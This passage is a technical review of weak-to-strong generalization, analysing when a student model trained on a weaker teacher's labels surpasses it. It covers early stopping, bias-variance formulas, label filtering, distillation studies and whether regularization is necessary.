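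$$B(t) = \sum_i b_i^2\left(\frac{\nu + \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}}{\lambda_i+\nu}\right)^2.$$

It falls throughout training, until only the part of the target that the average teacher misses is left. The variance is

$$V(t) = h(t)\,\sum_i b_i^2\,\frac{\nu\lambda_i}{(\lambda_i+\nu)^2}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(1-e^{-\lambda_j t})^2}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{(\lambda_j+\nu)^2}.$$

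The first sum is the teacher's variance, the random part of its error. The factor $h(t)$, which rises from 0 to 1, is the share of this variance that the student has copied. The weight $w_j$ determines how much of the random error lies along direction $j$, and is largest where $\lambda_j$ is close to $\nu$, at the edge of the teacher's capacity. A student can therefore learn a target in high-variance directions well before it copies most of the random error. Without early stopping, the bias and variance add up to the teacher's error.

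In the running example, $\nu = 1/9$ and the bias is $(0.1 + 0.9e^{-t})^2$, which is exactly the first term of the earlier error formula. The variance is $0.09\,h(t)$, which almost equals the second term because the tail accounts for 99.9 percent of the weight in $h(t)$.

Oliveira and Paquette describe the best stopping time as the point where bias and variance are equal. The error at this point is not the actual minimum, but it is never more than twice the minimum, because the bias at any earlier time and the variance at any later time are each at least half the error at this point. In the running example, bias and variance are equal at about $t = 40$, where the error is 0.020, while the lowest error, 0.0106, comes at about $t = 7.3$.

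### Quadratic gain at the right time

In the quadratic result for ReLU networks, the target is a single spherical harmonic of degree $k_0$ in $d$ dimensions, and the teacher has $M = d^\alpha$ units. About $d^k$ eigendirections have degree $k$, each with variance of order $d^{-(k+1)}$, and $\nu$ is of order $d^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The teacher can therefore learn components of degree below $\alpha$.

Let $\lambda_{(k_0)}$ be the variance at the target's degree, and stop the student at

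$$T = \frac{\log M + \log(1/L_{\text{TE}})}{\lambda_{(k_0)}}.$$

If $\alpha > k_0$, then

$$L_{\text{TE}} \asymp d^{-(\alpha-k_0)}, \qquad L_{\text{ST}}(T) \asymp L_{\text{TE}}^2,$$

where $\asymp$ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between positive constants as $d$ grows.

At time $T$ the student has learned all but a share $L_{\text{TE}}/M$ of what the teacher learned about the target, so the bias is at most $4L_{\text{TE}}^2$. The student has also copied only a share of order $L_{\text{TE}}^2$ of the teacher's variance, up to logarithms, so its own variance is of order $L_{\text{TE}}^3$, which is too small to affect the result.

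Oliveira and Paquette prove the same result, with the same exponent, for a broad class of activation functions besides ReLU, provided the activation lets the networks learn targets of the given degree. Tanh, for example, works for every odd degree. If the target has even degree, a tanh teacher's best fit is zero, and the student also stays at zero.

These theorems hold for deterministic approximations, and applying them to real ReLU networks still requires the universality assumption described earlier. Wu and colleagues prove an error bound for a similar approximation in their two-stage model, but the bound is additive, so it guarantees a small relative error only where it is much smaller than the student's error.

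In simulations with a degree-two target, $d = 28$ and teachers of 21,952 units, the student's average error at time $T$ was 1.067 times the square of the average teacher error, compared with 1.066 from the formulas. At $d = 8$ the predicted student error was 15 percent below the simulated average, so the approximation is less accurate in small dimensions. Students of different teachers had nearly identical errors until $T$, after which the errors visibly diverged, when each student was copying its own teacher's mistakes.

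### Stopping too early or too late

To vary the stopping time, Oliveira and Paquette replace the target's degree in the formula for $T$ with another degree $\gamma$. The resulting time $T_\gamma$ is of order $d^{\gamma+1}\log d$. By then the student has learned the teacher's components up to degree $\gamma$ and little beyond it. For a teacher with $\alpha > k_0$, the outcomes are as follows:

| Stopping degree | Student's error | Result |
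|---|---|---|
| $\gamma < k_0$ | Order 1 | Too early: far worse than the teacher |
| $k_0 \le \gamma \le (\alpha+k_0)/2$ | $L_{\text{TE}}^2$ | Quadratic gain |
| $(\alpha+k_0)/2 < \gamma < \alpha$ | $L_{\text{TE}}^{\rho}$ with $1 < \rho < 2$ | Weaker polynomial gain |
| $\gamma \ge \alpha$ | $L_{\text{TE}}$ | No gain beyond a constant factor |

The exponent in the third row is

$$\rho = \frac{3\alpha - k_0 - 2\gamma}{\alpha - k_0}.$$

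At the boundary between the second and third rows, an extra factor of $(\log d)^2$ can appear. If $\alpha \le k_0$, the teacher cannot learn the target, and both errors stay of order 1 at every stopping time.

For a degree-two target, a teacher with $d^7$ units has an error $L_{\text{TE}}$ of order $d^{-5}$. Stopping at degree 2 or 4 gives the student an error of order $d^{-10}$, or $L_{\text{TE}}^2$. At degree 6 the student's error is of order $d^{-7}$, or $L_{\text{TE}}^{1.4}$, and at degree 8 it is back to $d^{-5}$. Training can therefore run about $d^2$ times longer than necessary without lowering the exponent of $L_{\text{TE}}$. With a teacher of only $d^3$ units, stopping at degree 2 still gives a quadratic gain, but by degree 4, the next degree that a ReLU network can learn, the gain is at most a constant factor.

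Stopping too early can be worse than training for too long. A student that trains for too long ends up about as good as its teacher, but one that stops too early can have an error of order 1 even when the teacher's error is close to zero.

The general bound of Medvedev and colleagues does not show these phases. In this setting it no longer guarantees any improvement once $\gamma$ reaches $\alpha/2$, but it applies to real random networks without the universality assumption.

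### Targets with two components

For a target that mixes several degrees, let $k_0$ now be the highest degree. If the teacher can learn every component, so that $\alpha > k_0$, stopping at any degree from $k_0$ up to but not including $\alpha$ gives a student error of at most order $d^{-(\alpha-k_0)}L_{\text{TE}}$. The gain is therefore still polynomial for any such mixture, but it may not be quadratic.

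The two mixed targets described earlier both have the form

$$f^* = \sqrt{1-w}\;Y_2 + \sqrt{w}\;Y_4,$$

where $Y_2$ and $Y_4$ are harmonics of degree two and four with energy 1, and $w$ is small.

In the first example the teacher has $d^5$ units, enough to learn both components, and $w$ is of order $d^{-5}$. The teacher's error is of order $d^{-3}$ and consists almost entirely of random mistakes about the large degree-two component. A share of order $d^{-2}$ of these mistakes lies in degree-four directions. With $x = \lambda_{(4)}t$, the student's error is at least

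$$w\,e^{-2x} + A\,(1-e^{-x})^2, \qquad A \asymp d^{-5}.$$

The first term is the degree-four signal that the student has not yet learned, and the second is the teacher's degree-four mistakes that the student has already copied. All degree-four directions have the same variance, so the student cannot learn the signal without also copying the mistakes. The sum is smallest when $e^{-x} = A/(w+A)$, where it equals $wA/(w+A)$. This minimum is still of order $d^{-5}$, or $L_{\text{TE}}^{5/3}$, while a quadratic gain would give $d^{-6}$.

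The exact stopping time makes little difference to this outcome. A student that stops at $T_2$ has learned almost none of the degree-four component, but this leaves an error of only about $w$, again of order $d^{-5}$. If $w = A$, waiting until the best stopping time halves that error.

In the second example the teacher has $d^3$ units, which are now too few to fit the degree-four component, and $w = c/d$ for a constant $c$. The teacher's mistakes about the degree-two component and its failure to fit the degree-four component each contribute error of order $1/d$. Stopping at $T_2$ reduces the first contribution to order $1/d^2$, but no stopping time reduces the second. If the two contributions are equally large, the best student has about half its teacher's error.

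The teacher's error also goes to zero in this example, so a small teacher error is not enough to make a large relative gain possible. Both results for mixed targets come only from the formulas, because the network simulations used a single-degree target.

### The window in the running example

The running example has fixed dimensions, so we can measure its window directly. Stopping at any time between $t = 3.1$ and $t = 39$ keeps at least 90 percent of the best gain, and the gain falls to half its best value at about $t = 124$.

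This tolerance depends on the hundredfold gap between the signal and tail variances. The next table changes the tail variance while keeping the teacher's signal coefficient at 0.9 and its tail energy at 0.09. (A best-fitting random-feature teacher would need more features to reach this error when the tail variance is larger, about 819 instead of 83 in the last row.)

| Tail variance | Student passes teacher | Best stopping time | Lowest error | Half of best gain lost |
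|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 0.0106 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.023 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.075 | 5.1 |

A smaller gap lowers the best possible gain and shortens the period in which training can be stopped to get it. With a tail variance of 0.5, even stopping at the best time removes only a quarter of the teacher's error.

Classification error is lowest right after the start, so its window in the original example has no minimum training time. But the window ends sooner, and half of the largest gain is gone by about $t = 68$.

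### Why held-out weak labels cannot choose the stopping time

The usual way to time early stopping is to set some labels aside and stop when the loss on them starts to rise. With weak labels, that moment never comes in this model. The student's expected loss on new weak labels is

$$\sum_i a_i^2\,e^{-2\lambda_i t},$$

where $a_i$ are the teacher's coefficients. Every term shrinks as training continues. This is the same squared disagreement as the training loss, which in the running example keeps falling while the student's true error rises.

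Validation normally works because a model that memorizes random noise in its training labels gets worse at predicting new labels. But a teacher makes the same kinds of mistakes on held-out inputs as on training inputs, so a student that learns to copy those mistakes gets better at predicting the teacher's held-out labels.

The loss curve drops steeply until about $t = 3$, when the student has learned most of the signal, and then declines slowly as the student learns the tail. Stopping at this bend would preserve 88 percent of the best gain, but only because the part of the teacher that the student learns slowly happens to be wrong.

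Suppose the truth were instead the teacher's function plus a component of energy 0.10 that depends on a separate, independent input which both models ignore. The weak labels, the teacher's error and the target's energy would all stay the same. The student's error would equal its loss on the weak labels plus 0.10, so it would fall throughout training and never drop below the teacher's. Stopping at $t = 7.5$ would give an error of 0.177. No rule that uses only weak labels can make the right choice in both cases.

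### What a known spectrum or a few true labels would add

The student's spectrum can be estimated from unlabeled inputs, but using it to choose $T$ also requires knowing which directions carry the target. With that knowledge, the formula for $T$ needs no true labels. In the running example, a teacher with 83 features and an error of 0.10 gives $T = \log 83 + \log 10 \approx 6.7$, and the student's error at that time is 0.0106, almost the minimum. If we wrongly assumed that the target extended into the tail, we would divide by 0.01 instead of 1 and train until $t = 672$, when almost none of the gain is left.

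A few true labels can replace this knowledge. Suppose we save the student at times 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and estimate the error of each version on 50 noiseless true labels. For Gaussian inputs, the standard error of each estimate is about 20 percent of the true error. The true errors are 0.049, 0.014, 0.011, 0.012, 0.017 and 0.030, so the version with the lowest estimated error will usually be one of the middle four, which all keep more than 90 percent of the best gain. The choice is harder with a tail variance of 0.5, where the errors at times 2, 4 and 8 are 0.085, 0.081 and 0.097.

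In the original example, 50 true labels are more useful for choosing the stopping time than for training. By the asymptotic formula for minimum-norm regression, the strong model would have an error of about 0.028 if it were trained on those 50 labels alone. With 100 true labels, training on them directly would be better, because it would give an error of about 0.008, lower than any stopping time achieves with weak labels.

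### Training time and label count

Some students interpolate a finite set of weak labels, as in Wu and Sahai and in Zeinalpour and Najafi. Once these students have converged, further optimization does not reduce the gain, but more weak labels can remove it.

In the running example, the interpolating student does best with about 165 labels. It loses half of its best gain by about 630 labels and all of it at 1,001. The gain falls by half at about four times the best number of labels, compared with 17 times the best training time, so it is more sensitive to the number of labels. It also disappears completely at 1,001 labels, whereas an early-stopped student keeps some gain at every finite training time after it passes its teacher.

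Held-out weak labels are no better for choosing the number of training labels. The converged student's squared disagreement with the teacher on new inputs falls from 0.078 at 165 labels to 0.045 at 500 and zero at 1,001. Minimizing this disagreement would always mean using more labels, even though the true error rises.

Training time matters again once there are enough weak labels for a student trained to convergence to copy its teacher. The convolutional student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* depends on the number of labels in a similar way. Collecting more weak labels for a student that did well without early stopping may therefore make it necessary to choose a stopping time, which requires some information about the ground truth.

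## What language-model experiments show about overfitting to weak labels

When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on weak labels, many students reached their best accuracy partway through training and then got worse. The random-feature students decline in the same way, but the language models started from pretrained weights, and on one task their accuracy fell before they had seen any label twice.

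### Training length in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues studied three tasks. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, which they made from 22 public language datasets on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer.

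| Task | Form of the weak labels | Epochs | Checkpoint used | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Class probabilities | 2 | Most accurate on held-out weak labels | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The teacher's preferred move | 5 | Last | From near 0 with the weakest teachers to above 40% |
| Reward modeling | Preference probabilities | 1 | Last | About 10% |

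In reward modeling, accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout training when the two models were close in size. When the gap in size was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the single epoch (one pass over the training data).

These students saw each label only once, so they lost accuracy by learning to predict the teacher's mistakes on new inputs, not by memorizing repeated examples.

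Within a single epoch, every step uses new labels, so training longer is the same as using more weak labels. The student in Medvedev and colleagues' setting also gets a new label at each step. The reward-modeling students had not interpolated their labels. They trained until the data ran out, so the size of the dataset determined when they stopped.

To measure how much a better stopping time could help, the team picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on true test labels. In reward modeling, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, which is substantial when the usual PGR is about 10 percent. On the language datasets, it raised PGR by 15 points over the last checkpoint and by 10 points over the checkpoint chosen using held-out weak labels. The team calls this method "cheating" because it uses the true labels, and warns that evaluation noise may slightly inflate the best accuracies.

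Held-out weak labels therefore recovered roughly 5 of the 15 points. The subtraction is approximate because the figures are medians over many pairs of models. In the linear model of the previous section, held-out weak labels could not help at all, but the students on the language datasets went through their data twice, so they could also memorize individual labels. Held-out weak labels would reveal that kind of overfitting but not imitation, which may be why they captured only part of the benefit.

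The chess students trained for five epochs on 50,000 puzzles without early stopping. That gave them more opportunity to fit individual labels, but the published results do not show whether they fitted every label. Some students with much weaker teachers ended up less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning. The closest theoretical case is a student that starts with good output weights, rather than from zero, and moves toward a worse teacher.

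*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against excessive training on weak labels. It proves upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy). Experiments with language models and small neural networks support the bounds.

### Which mistakes students copy

On all three tasks, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. But larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

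They tested this idea by controlling the errors. In one experiment, which came close to the linear theory, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could represent the teacher exactly. The student trained on 13,000 hard labels with a light ridge penalty.

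- With the teacher's own labels, the student barely improved on the teacher and copied many of its errors.
- With true labels that the team had randomly flipped to give the same accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- With random flips added to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features, the student removed most of the effect of the flips but ended up close to that teacher's accuracy.

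These results agree with the theory that a student with many labels averages out independent noise but learns the errors that its features can express. The student did not quite copy the teacher, which the team attributes to the finite data and the penalty.

In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned whole models on several sets of labels that had the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. With a real weak model's errors, students often improved at first and then learned the errors. They overfit much faster when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn. With random errors, students often improved throughout training. The best stopping time therefore depends on how easily the student can learn the teacher's errors, even when accuracy is the same.

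The third experiment made copying the teacher trivial by adding a sentence to each question that stated the teacher's answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. In the linear models, this would be equivalent to moving the teacher's mistakes into a high-variance direction, where early stopping cannot remove them.

A student that has copied some mistakes may still have learned useful features. On a subset of the language datasets, a linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72 percent accuracy with the original model's features and 78 percent with the model's features after fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82 percent.

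### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective so that the student could keep disagreeing with its teacher. For a yes-or-no question, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_{\text{teacher}}(x)$ the teacher's. The auxiliary confidence loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big),$$

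where CE is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities. The hardened prediction $\hat f(x)$ is 1 for the half of the batch to which the student gives the highest probabilities, and 0 for the other half. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to its maximum during the first 20 percent of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

This is the same as ordinary training on a mixed label, $(1-\alpha)f_{\text{teacher}}(x) + \alpha\hat f(x)$. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, but the student ranks the example in the upper half of the batch. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the mixed label is

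$$0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.8.$$

A student that fit the mixed label exactly would still disagree with its teacher. When $\alpha$ is at least 0.5, the teacher's probability cannot move the mixed label to the other side of one half from the student's hardened prediction.

The loss therefore tends to preserve decisions that the student reaches early in training, when it has learned the task but few of the teacher's mistakes. If the student has already copied a mistake, the extra term reinforces it. This is explicit regularization, but it pulls the student toward its own predictions, not toward zero as a ridge penalty does. The quadratic limit on the gain assumes shrinkage toward zero, so it does not apply to this loss.

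With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The confidence loss reduced agreement with the teacher mainly on questions the teacher got wrong.

The confidence loss also made the stopping time less important. For large gaps between teacher and student, using true labels instead of weak ones to select the checkpoint added 15 points of PGR under ordinary fine-tuning but only about 5 points with the confidence loss. But the loss did not help much when copying the teacher was trivial. In the experiment that stated the teacher's answer in the question, average PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks.

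More familiar regularizers gave no significant improvement, though the team did not fully tune every method. They tried stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training; dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network; and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how fine-tuning can change each layer. They suggest that regularization could matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well.

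These negative results do not contradict the ridge theorems, which concern students with fixed features and new output weights. A pretrained model's weights start far from zero, so weight decay can erode useful knowledge as well as the teacher's mistakes. Li and Cai state that their linear analysis, which covers ridge regression and early stopping, does not cover nonlinear fine-tuning.

### Removing wrong labels

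Another way to limit overfitting is to remove wrong labels before training. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tested this on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH). They trained Llama 3 70B on labels from Llama 3 8B, and DeepSeek 67B on labels from DeepSeek 7B (the numbers are model sizes in billions of parameters).

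The teacher wrote ten solutions to each problem, and its most common answer became the weak label. The student first trained only on problems where enough of the ten solutions agreed. It then answered the discarded problems, and the researchers kept the answers on which the student's own solutions agreed. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets of labeled problems.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best agreement threshold for each method:

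| Models and test | Teacher | Student, all weak labels | Student, filtered labels | Student, both stages | Strong model, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

(The paper's main text gives 18.2 percent for the Llama 3 student trained on all MATH labels, but only the appendix's 27.2 percent matches the reported PGR.)

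Filtering clearly helped, but the evidence that students can beat models trained on true labels is weaker. The highest scores are the best of many thresholds compared on the test problems, which favors lucky results. The MATH test had 500 problems, so each accuracy near 20 or 30 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the apparent advantage over true labels. On a larger test of about 5,000 problems, the best two-stage DeepSeek student scored 21.3 percent, against 20.1 percent with true labels.

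Filtering too strictly removed the gain. When the Llama 3 student trained only on MATH problems where all ten solutions agreed, its accuracy fell to 22.6 percent, below its teacher's. Shi and colleagues attribute this drop to losing hard problems and variety. As they raised the agreement threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

This experiment does not isolate the effect of label count, because filtering also changes the labels' accuracy and the difficulty of the problems. It does not measure the effect of training length either, because every student trained for two epochs, or about 110 updates on the 7,000 unfiltered GSM8K problems. The team reports only final test accuracy, so it is unclear whether the students had interpolated their labels or had been more accurate earlier in training. The results show that wrong labels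 harm the student, but the experiment does not closely match the conditions of any of the proofs.

Filtering made less difference on SciQ, a set of science questions. The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 87.3 to 87.9 percent with a teacher that was 83.8 percent accurate. Burns and colleagues had likewise found that keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60 percent of labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80 percent were.

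A later study separates the quality of the labels from their number. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a weak label is correct. This network needs true labels, but they can come from a different dataset. The comparison methods differ only in how they select examples, and the training recipe stays fixed. The following results are average accuracies, in percent, on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

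| Student | Teacher | Student before fine-tuning | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Both students were far more accurate than their teachers before fine-tuning, so most of their gain came from pretraining. The experiment therefore tests whether weak labels can improve a student that is already better than its teacher. Random weak labels helped Qwen3 considerably and OLMo 2 very little, while selected labels brought both models close to the results with true labels.

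The Qwen3 student trained on random weak labels also did not come close to copying its teacher. Their accuracies differ by 33.4 points, so they must disagree on at least a third of the test questions. Like the chess students, these models resemble the theoretical student that starts with good output weights, but here the weak labels improved the student.

### Do too many teacher labels remove the gain?

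Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models as evidence that too many weak labels can remove the gain, as in their theorem. In that study, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students to match a teacher's predicted probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). This method, called distillation, is usually used to make a small model perform more like a large one, but the team also included teachers that were smaller than their students.

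The teacher and student models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the longest training runs used 512 billion tokens. The team varied the sizes of both models and the amount of training data for each. In one set of runs, they trained students of five sizes on at least four amounts of teacher-labeled text per size. They measured each model's loss on real text rather than its agreement with the teacher, and found that some students beat their teachers.

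The team then fitted a formula to the results. For a student with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens from a teacher with loss $L_{\text{TE}}$, the predicted loss has the form

$$L_{\text{ST}} = L_{\text{TE}} + g\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{c},$$

where $A$, $B$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants. The factor $g$ is also positive and depends on how well the teacher and student learn.

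The team chose the formula so that the student's loss approaches the teacher's as $N$ and $D$ grow without limit, reasoning that an infinitely capable student could model any teacher. They assumed this limit rather than measuring it, so it is not evidence that unlimited labels remove the gain.

The formula also cannot describe a student whose advantage over its teacher shrinks with more training. Its second term is always positive, so it predicts that the student will have a higher loss than its teacher and that more tokens will bring the student's loss down toward the teacher's. Any student that beats its teacher therefore shows up as an error in the fit. Since the formula typically matched the measured losses to within about 1 percent, any such advantage was probably small compared with the total loss.

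Two other findings in the study could be mistaken for evidence that too many labels cause harm. With enough training data, students did worse than the same models trained on real text, which serves as the true labels, but this doesn't show that they did worse than their teacher. Some students also eventually got worse as the teacher improved, which is an effect of teacher quality rather than the number of labels.

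The main text therefore shows that gains occur, but not that they disappear as labels are added. In an appendix, Busbridge and colleagues examine the students that beat their teachers more closely, so any direct support for Zeinalpour and Najafi's reading would have to come from there.

Even a measured decline would not test their theorem directly. Their student trains to convergence on each set of labels, whereas most of the distilled models trained on each piece of text only once. Using more labels also meant training for longer, as in Burns and colleagues' reward modeling, so early stopping could explain a decline equally well. The runs in *From Linear to Nonlinear* come closer to separating the effect of more labels from that of longer training, because they vary the label count and track training accuracy, but their student is a small convolutional network. A comparable test with language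 models would train students on increasing numbers of weak labels, each until it had fitted all of its labels.

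## Is regularization necessary for surpassing the teacher?

Early stopping, ridge penalties and small samples all keep a student from copying its teacher. A student can surpass its teacher without a penalty or early stopping, so regularization in that narrow sense is not necessary. If the term covers anything that prevents copying, regularization is necessary by definition.

### The argument that the student must copy

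The case for necessity has three premises:

1. The student can represent the function that produces the weak labels.
2. That function is fixed, so the same input always gets the same label, including the same mistake.
3. Training minimizes the student's expected disagreement with the labels over the whole input distribution.

Under these premises, complete training makes the student a copy of its teacher. The argument is valid, so at least one premise must fail wherever a student has been proven to surpass its teacher.

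| Premise that fails | Reason | Students that gain this way |
|---|---|---|
| The student can represent the labeling function | It lacks some of the teacher's features | Those of Dong and colleagues, and the narrow students of Zeinalpour and Najafi |
| The labels are a fixed function of the input | Mistakes occur at random | Students trained on randomly flipped labels |
| The student fits the labels everywhere | Training stops early | Those of Medvedev and colleagues |
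| The student fits the labels everywhere | A penalty changes the objective | Those of Moniri and Hassani |
| The student fits the labels everywhere | The weak labels are limited | Those of Wu and Sahai, and the shared-feature students of Zeinalpour and Najafi |

In one version of Xue and colleagues' example, the student cannot represent its teacher's noise, and in the other it has too few labels to learn it. A student with pretrained output weights can beat its teacher partway through training, but it also ends up as a copy of the teacher if all three premises hold.

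### Three versions of the claim

"Regularization is necessary" can mean any of the following:

- The student needs an explicit penalty or an early stop.
- The student needs a preference among the predictors that fit its labels.
- Something must keep the student from equaling the teacher.

The interpolation results of Wu and Sahai and of Zeinalpour and Najafi refute the claim about penalties and early stops.

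The claim that something must prevent copying is true but uninformative, because two equal predictors always have equal errors. It is more useful to ask what the disagreement between student and teacher must consist of. Write $e = f_{\text{teacher}} - f^*$ for the teacher's error and $\delta = f_{\text{teacher}} - f_{\text{student}}$ for the disagreement. The student's own error is then $e - \delta$, and

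$$\text{gain} = \|e\|^2 - \|e-\delta\|^2 = 2\langle e, \delta\rangle - \|\delta\|^2.$$

The student surpasses the teacher when the overlap between their disagreement and the teacher's error is more than half the disagreement's energy. In the running example with early stopping, the disagreement at $t = 7.5$ has energy 0.077 and is almost all tail error, and the gain is 0.089. At $t = 1$ the disagreement has energy 0.198, but more than half of it is signal the student has not yet learned, and the gain is −0.086.

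### Is the need for a preference a real requirement?

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) reserve "regularization" for methods that give up some fit to the training data in return for lower complexity. They use "inductive bias" for a rule that only breaks ties among predictors with a perfect fit. They discuss ordinary learning rather than teachers and students, but in their terms the minimum-norm student has an inductive bias and no regularization.

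The claim that a student needs such a preference is then almost trivial, because any algorithm that returns one of the many interpolators has selected it somehow. Whether the student surpasses the teacher depends on which interpolator the algorithm returns.

The running example shows how much depends on this. Gradient descent converges to the interpolator nearest to its starting weights, whether or not it starts at zero. Each student below fits the same 150 weak labels perfectly:

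| Interpolator that the student returns | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the target's weights | 0.023 |
| Nearest to zero | 0.036 |
| Nearest to the teacher's weights | 0.10 |
| Nearest to zero, after rescaling every feature to variance 1 | 0.87 |
| Nearest to random tail weights of energy 1 | 0.89 |

The rescaled student can express the same functions as the original one and differs only in how large its weights must be to express them. It now needs smaller weights for a given amount of tail energy, so the preference for small weights no longer favors the signal.

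Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that how simple a single model is depends on the language used to describe it. Classical theory ties small classes of models to good predictions, but they know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of individual models. A preference for small weights is therefore a substantive assumption about the problem. In weak-to-strong training, it amounts to assuming that the target lies mostly in high-variance directions and the teacher's mistakes mostly do not. That assumption can be wrong, so the claim that students need this particular preference would be nontrivial.

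### When do limited data count as regularization?

Zeinalpour and Najafi conclude that finite data and finite width "can themselves regularize a two-stage learner". Limited data does not count as regularization under the definition of Sterkenburg and colleagues, because the student does not sacrifice any fit to its training labels. But the student fits the teacher less closely on the rest of the distribution, much as a ridge student does, so the term is reasonable if one measures fit over the whole distribution.

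To test whether a student's gain depends on a shortage of labels, we can ask what would happen with unlimited labels. The shared-feature student would lose its gain, so its gain does depend on the shortage. Xue and colleagues' student that cannot represent its teacher's noise would keep its gain, so limited data does not explain it.

Even where the shortage of labels is essential, it does not fully explain why a student surpasses the teacher. All five students in the table have the same 150 labels, yet two are far worse than the teacher. Limited data allow the student to differ from the teacher, and the algorithm's inductive bias determines whether the difference is an improvement.

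### Mistakes that occur at random

Suppose that every input has a true class, 1 or −1, and that a labeler gives the wrong class 20 percent of the time, independently for each label. The average label for an input is then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ times its true class. A student that can represent this average and minimizes expected squared loss on unlimited labels will converge to it. The sign of its output is right for every input, so the classification error falls from 20 percent to zero without a penalty, an early stop or a shortage of labels. (The squared error falls only from 0.8 to 0.16, because the outputs are too small.)

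This is a clear counterexample to the claim that regularization is necessary, but most teachers do not fit it because they repeat their mistakes. A language model that samples its answers comes closer, as does a person who makes careless slips. Even then, the student surpasses only the labeler's single answers. A majority vote among 11 independent answers from this labeler would already be right 98.8 percent of the time.

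The student still learns the mistakes that the labeler repeats. Suppose the labeler always gets the same 10 percent of inputs wrong and errs at random on one in nine of its answers to the rest. Its error is again 20 percent, but a student with unlimited labels can only get down to 10 percent.

With a finite number of labels, the student also needs some way to average out the random mistakes. A student that gives each new input the label of the nearest training input fits every weak label. In a problem where neighbors nearly always share a true class, it is wrong 20 percent of the time, however many labels it has. If it instead takes a majority vote among the 11 nearest labels, its error drops to about 1.2 percent, but it no longer fits every label, so the vote is regularization even in the strict sense. The minimum-norm interpolator can avoid this trade-off when it has enough low-variance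 directions to absorb the mistakes.

### Mistakes that the student cannot represent

A student can also keep its advantage over the teacher when the teacher always makes the same mistakes and labels are unlimited, as long as the student cannot represent the teacher's function. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove a general result of this kind for squared error in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

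In their model, pretraining gives each network a fixed set of features, and fine-tuning picks a function of those features from some class. Let $V$ be the set of functions the student can reach. The theorem requires $V$ to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and to contain the target. All linear functions of the features form a convex class, so training only the last layer of a network qualifies. The teacher can be any function. The student is the member of $V$ with the smallest expected squared disagreement with the teacher, and then

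$$L_{\text{student}} \le L_{\text{teacher}} - \|f_{\text{teacher}} - f_{\text{student}}\|^2.$$

The last term is called the misfit. The student's gain is at least as large as its misfit.

The proof treats the student as the projection of the teacher onto $V$. Move the student a small fraction $s$ of the way toward the target. By convexity the new function is still in $V$, so it cannot be closer to the teacher than the student was:

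$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2s\,\langle \delta,\; f^* - f_{\text{student}}\rangle + s^2\,\|f^* - f_{\text{student}}\|^2 \;\ge\; \|\delta\|^2.$$

Subtracting $\|\delta\|^2$, dividing by $s$ and letting $s$ go to zero gives $\langle \delta, f^* - f_{\text{student}}\rangle \le 0$. Since $f^* - f_{\text{student}} = \delta - e$, we get $\langle e, \delta\rangle \ge \|\delta\|^2$. By the formula for the gain, the gain is then at least $\|\delta\|^2$.

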